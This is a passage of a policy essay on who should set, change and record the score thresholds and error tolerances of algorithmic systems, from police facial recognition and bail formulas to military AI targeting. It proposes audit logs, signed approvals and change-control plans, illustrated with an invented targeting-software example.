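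POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. The false discovery rate was about 0.5 percent, and the false positive rate was 0.0003 percent, or roughly one face in 330,000. At the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000, the force would have had about 550 false alerts instead of 10. The stricter threshold may explain part of the difference, although POST gives the threshold as 0.6. Shorter watchlists may also contribute.

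London police tightened their threshold and still made hundreds of arrests. But the figures do not include wanted people who walked past a camera without setting off an alert. In a field test in Essex, the software identified only 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its facial recognition cameras after academics found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. A higher threshold might not solve this problem, because the bias may have come from the cameras being better at recognising Black people who were on the watchlist rather than from false matches.

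In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man who had sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The judges held that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. They did not set a maximum error rate. The ruling is relevant to targeting because the judges objected to choices that officers made before the software matched anybody.

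Some authorities now publish the settings for each deployment of facial recognition cameras. The government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists a three-day operation at the Welsh port of Holyhead, with a threshold of 0.64 and 1,942 people on the watchlist. The camera detected 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. The US military had no comparable record when journalists asked whether it had used AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

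### Bail recommendations in Wisconsin

In the police systems, the score leads directly to an alert or a list of matches. The bail system in Dane County, Wisconsin, has a step between the score and the recommendation. Software uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to estimate the risks that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It rates the first two risks on six levels and the third as yes or no. A separate formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation, so officials could change the number of people recommended for bail by changing the formula, without changing anybody's score.

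Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw a formula's recommendation. The formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases. The judge imposed it in about 25 percent of cases without a recommendation and about 26 percent of cases with one. When shown a recommendation for cash bail, the judge rejected it 48 percent of the time, so the formula's author was far from deciding outcomes in this court.

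But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the recommendations the judge rejected were not necessarily the mistaken ones.

This design measures how the recommendations change the error rate, even though the total number of unnecessary bail decisions is unknown. The two randomly chosen groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well, so if the judge releases two more such people per 100 cases after seeing recommendations, the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on two fewer.

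Which system is better also depends on how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with a missed offence. In an invented example with 1,000 people, a judge misses 150 offenders and imposes unnecessary bail on 150 people. The formula alone misses only 120 offenders but imposes unnecessary bail on 260 people. If w is the cost of an unnecessary bail decision and a missed offence costs 1, the totals are:

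judge: 150 + 150w

formula: 120 + 260w

The formula is better only if w is below about 0.27. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail is a tenth as bad as a missed offence should prefer the formula, and someone who thinks they are equally bad should prefer the judge, even if both agree on every fact about the two systems. Ben-Michael and colleagues test a range of values for w and identify those for which the data clearly favour one system, leaving the rest undecided.

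In interim results from real data, the formula alone tended to impose unnecessary bail more often than the judge, so it looks worse the more weight one gives to that mistake. For new violent crimes, it also made significantly more mistakes in total than the judge did without it.

The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson surveyed people to estimate how they weigh such harms. Respondents chose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime, so they imagined bearing both harms themselves, as in the earlier biopsy example. Their answers suggested that even a short stay in jail is a serious harm, and that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention.

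### Child protection and immigration detention

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using records the county already holds about the family. County policy requires an investigation at the highest scores unless a supervisor overrides it. That threshold is a policy choice, separate from the calculation of the score. The score estimates how likely the child is to end up in foster care, which depends partly on the authorities' later decisions. If they have removed children too readily from some families, the software can learn to give similar families high scores.

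Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault gave workers some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is rare evidence that reviewers can catch some of a real system's mistakes. However, the workers had the advantage of knowing what the caller had said about the child, which the software did not use.

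US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used software to recommend whether to detain or release migrants it had arrested. Reuters reported in 2018 that the agency had altered the software the previous year so that it no longer recommended release at any risk score. Officers could still release people, but only by overriding the software each time. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the agency's New York office to assess each person individually before refusing release.

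### Why thresholds move, and how far war is different

Pressure for output helped change the threshold in the British police database, as it reportedly did in Gaza. The British case was milder because the council returned to an earlier setting instead of choosing a new, lower one, and because the matches were meant to be leads for further investigation. The immigration agency's change seems to have come from a policy of detaining more people rather than a shortage of cases.

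The Metropolitan Police is the main exception, since it raised its threshold and kept it there. The difference may depend on who notices the mistakes. A false alert from a live camera leads officers to stop an innocent person, who can complain or sue. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime activist, took the force to court after officers detained him for 30 minutes because of a false match. People whose photographs are wrongly returned by a database search usually never find out, but investigators notice at once when a stricter threshold gives them fewer names. The council therefore heard complaints about the stricter setting from its forces but probably heard very little from the people that setting protected.

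This imbalance is likely to be worse in war. Commanders notice when a target list is too short, but a civilian on the list cannot complain before the strike and may not survive it. Choudhury, by contrast, could say where he had been, and he went home after nine hours. London officers can ask a person's name and learn within minutes whether an alert was right. Even in the bail system, where some outcomes remain unknown, the court learns whether the people it released came back.

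Criminals also try to avoid recognition, for instance by covering their faces, but few can study how the software works and train others to evade it, as an armed group can. An army therefore has a better reason than a police force to keep its exact threshold secret. This does not justify hiding the threshold from the army's own inspectors or from a court with security clearance.

Police experience may be a poor guide to how armies behave, because the police thought a false match did little harm, whereas an army has strong reasons to avoid killing civilians. Such killings can break the law, waste weapons and turn the population against it. We therefore can't assume that armies will lower their thresholds whenever they run short of targets. But these reasons restrain an army only if it finds out about its mistakes, which is harder for an army than for the police. Even British inspectors who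 could visit police forces and examine their practices could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to a wrongful arrest.

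## Rules and proposals: who may set, change and record the parameters

British police chiefs could loosen their face-matching threshold without asking anyone outside the police. Armies have many more rules about the use of force, but most of those written for AI concern weapons or the officer who approves a strike. An adequate rule on settings would specify who may choose the target-category definition, the threshold and the error tolerance. It would also require a new test after each change and a record of who made the change. None of the published rules discussed below does all of this for decision-support software, though several contain parts an army could use.

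### American rules on weapons and on the software behind them

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023. It aims to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, but sets no acceptable failure rate. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. If machine learning or anything else changes how a weapon operates, the military must test it again.

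These provisions apply to weapon systems, including software within a weapon that points out possible targets to its operator. They do not apply to separate software that compiles a target list at a headquarters, so an officer who lowers that software's confidence threshold needs neither the senior approval nor the new test. Lyngaas reports that other law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

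Some members of Congress want to extend the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a clause in the House version of the annual defence bill that would cover AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to relax the restrictions as the technology improved.

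Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares this clause with the Senate's version of the defence bill and with several separate bills from senators. The House clause would require rules on human responsibility, testing and traceability. The Senate version covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, and would require testing in realistic conditions, a review before fielding, and a central store of failure reports. Commanders or operators would have to be able to supervise the system and stop it from using force. In July 2026 the two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

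None of the provisions that Just Security describes makes a named official responsible for a confidence threshold. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest, because it would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". If a class could include everyone whom a system nominates at a given threshold, one officer would be accountable for the whole list. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain outputs to a person for further review, but someone would still have to set another threshold for how uncertain an output must be to require that review.

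Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but let the Secretary of Defense waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate did not exceed that of trained people. Such a test is easy to pass if the law does not specify which error rate to compare. In the earlier example of a million people, software that flagged nobody would be wrong in only 2 percent of cases, a rate few analysts could match.

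Another version of the test would compare how many targets the AI system and human analysts each find. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and human analysts 84 percent. If these figures are the shares of tanks found, a developer could lower Maven's threshold until it also found 84 percent, but it would then misidentify more trucks as tanks. A fair comparison needs both the miss rate and the false positive rate, measured at the threshold the army will use. The Senate's defence bill adopts Slotkin's ban without the waiver, so it presumably also drops the error-rate condition attached to the waiver.

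Under a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. The instruction does not cover the settings of targeting software, but it weakens the argument that recording them would be too much work.

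### Britain, NATO and Israel

A 2022 British policy requires the armed forces' AI systems to perform within acceptable limits. Staff must review and test those limits regularly, especially when a system learns from new data or moves to a new setting. The policy does not specify who decides which error rate is acceptable for a target list. JSP 936, a directive published in 2024, puts the policy into practice. Parts of the Ministry of Defence now also have Responsible AI Senior Officers, who could keep a register of thresholds. *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025) describes these officers' work.

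NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for clear human responsibility, traceability, and testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. They apply to more than weapons, which is useful because NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. But they are general, and each member must decide for itself who must sign off on a change of threshold.

The IDF has said publicly that its Intelligence Directorate issues the standing procedure defining who and what may be a target, and that the officers who identify targets are not the ones who decide to strike them. Its statement does not identify anyone who sets a threshold or an acceptable error rate, or describe any test required after a software change.

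The IDF could answer that Lavender has no threshold for anyone to be responsible for, because it calls Lavender a database and does not acknowledge that it contains scores. That would be harder to say of the Gospel, which by the IDF's own account suggests that analysts look at objects with "greater potential" of belonging to an armed group. To do that, the Gospel must have some way to separate those objects from the rest, and someone must have chosen it.

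### Legal reviews of new methods

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would ever be unlawful. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method. Including it seems reasonable, because an army that chooses its targets by score has adopted a new way of fighting, and the lawfulness of an attack depends on the choice of target.

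A legal review at the time of purchase would miss most later changes to the settings. The ICRC's guide to legal reviews recommends a new review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that changes its function. An army could claim that lowering a threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves the function unchanged because the program is the same, even though the lower threshold produces a longer list that might contain several times as many civilians. Lawyers could prevent this argument by approving a system only for a stated definition, population and range of thresholds, and requiring a new review for any use outside those limits.

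Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority of states are known to carry them out systematically. The article could therefore force an army to examine its settings before a war, but it gives outsiders no way to check that the army has done so.

### The talks in Geneva

The main international negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which attack on the basis of sensor data and "predefined target characteristics" (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The person who activates such a weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit. Because no one approves each strike, the target definition and the confidence threshold matter even more than in a decision-support system.

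In 2023 a group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The ICRC would go further and ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would make the choice of threshold irrelevant for those weapons, because no level of confidence would permit their use.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), member states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before.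 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The public evidence on targeting thresholds comes mostly from the United States and Israel, so a treaty that neither joined would not cover the best-known systems.

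A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would also leave out software that nominates targets for a person to approve. An army could keep a system outside the treaty by adding an approver, even one who spent 20 seconds on each name. Campaigners have begun to look beyond autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) draws on its research into the digital tools that Israel used in Gaza. A non-binding declaration that the United States launched in 2023 already covers military AI in general. States that endorse it accept that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and that defence staff should be able to audit the methods, data and documentation. The declaration does not specify which settings those officials must approve.

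### Whether anyone applies the existing rules

On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. The division in charge of this work had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete in April, and that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

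The GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without monitoring, a targeting system's measured error rate can go out of date without anyone noticing.

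The survey covered 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets, so the review does not show that the Pentagon has fielded dangerous software. But it does show that the tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, which ranks below a department instruction. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. However, Pentagon officials had told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

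Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a university and two policy institutes. None represented the Pentagon, so nobody at the hearing could have been required to explain who sets Maven's thresholds.

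Without records, the Pentagon may not be able to explain this either. A US spokesperson said the military had no way of knowing whether it had used AI in particular strikes. The military therefore could not establish which threshold had applied.

The attack on the school in Minab suggests that a record should also cover the warnings that officers override. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, although the Pentagon had not publicly concluded its investigation. If those reports are right, someone noticed the problem in time. A rule that only a named senior officer may override such a warning, and only in writing, might have protected the children better than a more accurate classifier.

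### Who should hold the authority

Technical staff understand the settings best. They can tell whether a score is calibrated and can change a threshold in minutes. But they usually know little about the law or about what a missed fighter might do, and some of them work for contractors outside the chain of command. They also want to show that their system works, which may tempt them to report whichever error rate looks best. They should run the tests and make the changes, but someone else should decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

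Intelligence officers know the armed group and can say whether its drivers or paymasters take part in fighting. They are quick, and in Israel they already write the definitions. But in testimony about Gaza, officers described being pressed to supply more targets, and an officer judged by the length of the list has a reason to lower the threshold. He may also have labelled the training examples, which would make him a poor judge of whether the labels were too broad. If intelligence officers also control the threshold, they decide most of what the commander sees.

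The operational commander has a better legal claim to set the threshold, since he answers for the attack. He also knows how urgent it is and whether his troops could wait for a better identification. Conditions differ between districts, so a single threshold set far away may suit none of them. But the commander is also the person most likely to want more targets, and he needs technical staff to explain what a score means. If every commander chose his own setting, a civilian's risk of being listed would also depend on which unit covered his street.

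A joint board of lawyers, statisticians, intelligence officers and a representative of the commander would combine their expertise. Its members would also have different incentives, so at least one of them would have the job of questioning a request for a longer list. But boards are slow, and they spread responsibility so thinly that each member can blame the others. Military Times quotes Representative Don Bacon complaining in a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". A board would make this worse unless one named person signed its decisions and answered for them.

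Ministers are the only candidates for setting the parameters whom a parliament can question in public and voters can remove. They can also refuse a request from the armed forces, as the Secretary of Defense could under the casualty cut-off value, though nearly all the requests in 2003 were approved. However, ministers know the least about the software, and they can't review a threshold every week. They may also prefer not to know the error rate, so that they can't be blamed for accepting it.

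It is probably best to divide responsibility for the settings, because they require different kinds of judgement. How broadly to define the enemy and how many mistakes to accept are questions of law and policy, and the answers rarely change. The threshold that keeps a list within the accepted error rate depends on measurement and may change every month.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who may make it stricter at once |
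|---|---|---|
| Category definition | Minister, on published legal criteria | Board or commander |
| Error tolerance | Minister | Board or commander |
| Threshold | Board, through one named official | Commander |
| Tests and log | Technical staff, with checkers from outside the targeting unit | Nobody may switch them off |

Under this scheme, a commander who distrusts the list can raise the threshold immediately but needs permission to lower it. This corrects for the imbalance noted earlier, that commanders can complain about a short list but civilians cannot object to being on it. However, a fighter who stays off the list because of the rule may go on to kill someone, and that person had no say either. The rule makes sense only if an army considers a wrong strike worse than a missed one, as the presumption of civilian status implies.

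Soldiers could fairly object that a board that meets once a month and starts each test from nothing is too slow for war. The board could therefore test several thresholds in advance and approve all those that stayed within the minister's tolerance. A commander could then switch between them in a minute, and would need the board only for an untested setting. The audit described earlier would take a hundred analysts a little over two days, so even a new setting need not take weeks. In the meantime, troops could still return fire, and analysts could still nominate people without the software.

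The hardest case is the first week of a surprise attack, when an army has no tests that fit the new conditions. It should start from its strictest setting and treat every nomination as a lead to investigate. It is better to have this rule in place beforehand, even though some commanders would find it intolerable after an attack like that of 7 October 2023. A government is most likely to accept too many mistakes in such a week.

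### One change on paper

A useful record lets someone who was not involved work out what the army changed, what it expected to happen and when the permission expires. In the invented example below, an army uses software called Heron to nominate members of an armed group for analysts to check. The army's targeting chief has asked for a lower threshold.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Software version | Heron 4.2, no change |
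| Category definition | Members of the armed wing with a lasting role in fighting; excludes police, rescue workers and former members |
| Training labels | 1,900 fighters and 6,000 civilians, 700 of them police or rescue workers; two analysts labelled each person separately |
| Threshold | Lowered from 0.92 to 0.90 |
| Effect on the list | Adds 600 names to the existing 4,000 |
| Test | 200 of the existing names and 200 of the added ones, checked against sources that Heron does not use; undecided cases count as wrong |
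| Wrong names on the whole list | 7 percent (95 percent interval: 4 to 9) |
| Wrong names among those added | 18 percent (13 to 24) |
| Detection rate of reviewers | 80 percent (67 to 89), from 50 wrong names planted in their files |
| Error tolerance | 10 percent for the whole list and 25 percent for any added group; the upper end of the interval must stay below both |
| Requested by | Chief of targeting, by name |
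| Approved by | Chair of the settings board, by name, on 4 March at 14:10 |
| Expires | 3 April |
| New test required | After any change to the version, definition or labels; after a mass displacement; or if 13 of the 100 names in a weekly sample are wrong |
| Earlier setting | 0.92, which returns automatically on expiry or when a new test is due |

The error rate among the added names matters most, because those are the people this decision puts at risk. About 7 percent of the names on the whole list are wrong, but nearly one in five of the added names is wrong. The change adds about 492 fighters and 108 other people. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong names and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the fighters, the army will approve about 467 more fighters and 22 more civilians for attack, and the chair of the board has to sign for those 22 civilians.

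Critics can object that such a number is falsely precise. Across the two intervals, the number of civilians could be anywhere from 9 to 47, and it could be higher still if the checkers make some of the same mistakes as Heron. The record should therefore give the range and list the assumptions beside it. Even a range this wide shows that the change is not harmless, and it lets the chair refuse the change if 47 would be too many.

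The weekly sample is meant to catch a decline in accuracy before the permission expires. If 7 percent of the names are still wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain 13 or more wrong names only about one week in 50. If the true error rate had doubled, a sample would contain that many in about three weeks out of five, so the army would probably notice within two weeks. A smaller decline would take longer to notice.

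Officers may have moved some of the 600 names into a target bank, or approved them for attack, before the earlier threshold is restored. When the permission ends, the software must therefore also suspend every pending nomination that depended on the lower threshold until an analyst has established the person's status in some other way. The log should give each nomination the number of the record under which it was made, so that investigators can find every strike that resulted from one decision.

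Some people will find the document repugnant because an official who signs it accepts the deaths of civilians. They may also fear that officers who know a 10 percent error rate is acceptable could treat it as an allowance and stop looking for mistakes once they are below it. The wording can reduce this danger by defining the tolerance as the point at which the army must stop using the software. It should also state that the tolerance gives nobody permission to attack a person whose status is in doubt, and that every name still needs its own verification.

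The objection also applies to an army without such a paper, which will make the same mistakes and have nobody to answer for them. Signing for an error rate makes the choice uncomfortable, which is a reason to require a signature. The signature could become evidence in court, so officials may try to avoid measuring the rate. A rule therefore has to ban software that has no current test, because otherwise officers who measure their mistakes would face more legal risk than those who do not.

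### What medical regulators do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faces a similar problem with software that reads scans. Manufacturers want to improve their programs often, and a full review of every change would take too long. Since 2022 a statute has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If a modified version fails its test, the manufacturer should not release it. Changes outside the plan generally need a new review.

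An army could use the same method for the settings board. The plan for Heron might allow thresholds from 0.90 to 0.95 and retraining on new data under the same definition of the category, as long as each version passed the same test. Adding police officers to the category would fall outside the plan, however well the software performed, because it would change who may be attacked and not just how well the software finds them. This would allow quick adjustments while reserving the most serious changes for a minister.

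The comparison with medicine has limits. A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, but an army has less reliable evidence of whether its system was right, and its enemy adapts to avoid detection. An army's permissions should therefore expire sooner, and its plans should allow less change. The FDA is also independent of the companies it regulates, whereas an army that approved its own plans would develop, use and regulate the same system.

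Someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a parliamentary committee, therefore needs to read the records. The army could keep the threshold, the features and the training data secret from the public but publish much of the rest. For example, it could report that it had changed a threshold four times in a year, that the latest estimate of wrong names was between 4 and 9 percent, and that reviewers had rejected a tenth of the nominations. An armed group would learn little from these figures about how to hide.
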